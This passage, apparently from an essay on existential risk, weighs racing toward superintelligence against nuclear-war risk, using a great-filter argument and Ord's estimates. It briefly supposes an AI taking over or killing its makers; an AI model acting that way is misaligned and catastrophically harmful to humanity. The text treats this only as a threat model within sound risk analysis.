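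Hurrying to build superintelligence before a nuclear war happens could also make the war more likely to come first. Ten calm years carry a 4.9 percent chance of nuclear war, but five years of racing, with triple the yearly risk, carry a 7.3 percent chance. Speeding AI up reduces the nuclear danger only if governments can do it without frightening one another, which would probably require the sort of agreement that could also support a pause.

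Some people argue that the apparent absence of other civilisations is a further reason to worry about earlier dangers. *Superintelligence 27*, a guide for a reading group on Bostrom's book, presents this as an objection by Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no sign of other civilisations, so some step between a star's birth and a civilisation that spreads through space must be extremely hard to pass. AI takeover is probably not that step, because an AI that replaced its makers could spread just as visibly as they could. The step might instead be something that destroys civilisations before they build such an AI. The argument is weak evidence about nuclear war, because the hard step may be the origin of life, which we have already passed, and an AI could also kill its makers without leaving their planet. Even if the argument were sound, it would support working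 directly on the earlier dangers as much as rushing through them.

Someone who thinks AI is far more dangerous than nuclear war still needs an estimate of the nuclear risk to judge any of these proposals. On Ord's figures, a measure that cut the AI risk by a hundredth but doubled the nuclear risk would lower the first by 0.1 percentage points and raise the second by the same amount, leaving humanity no safer.
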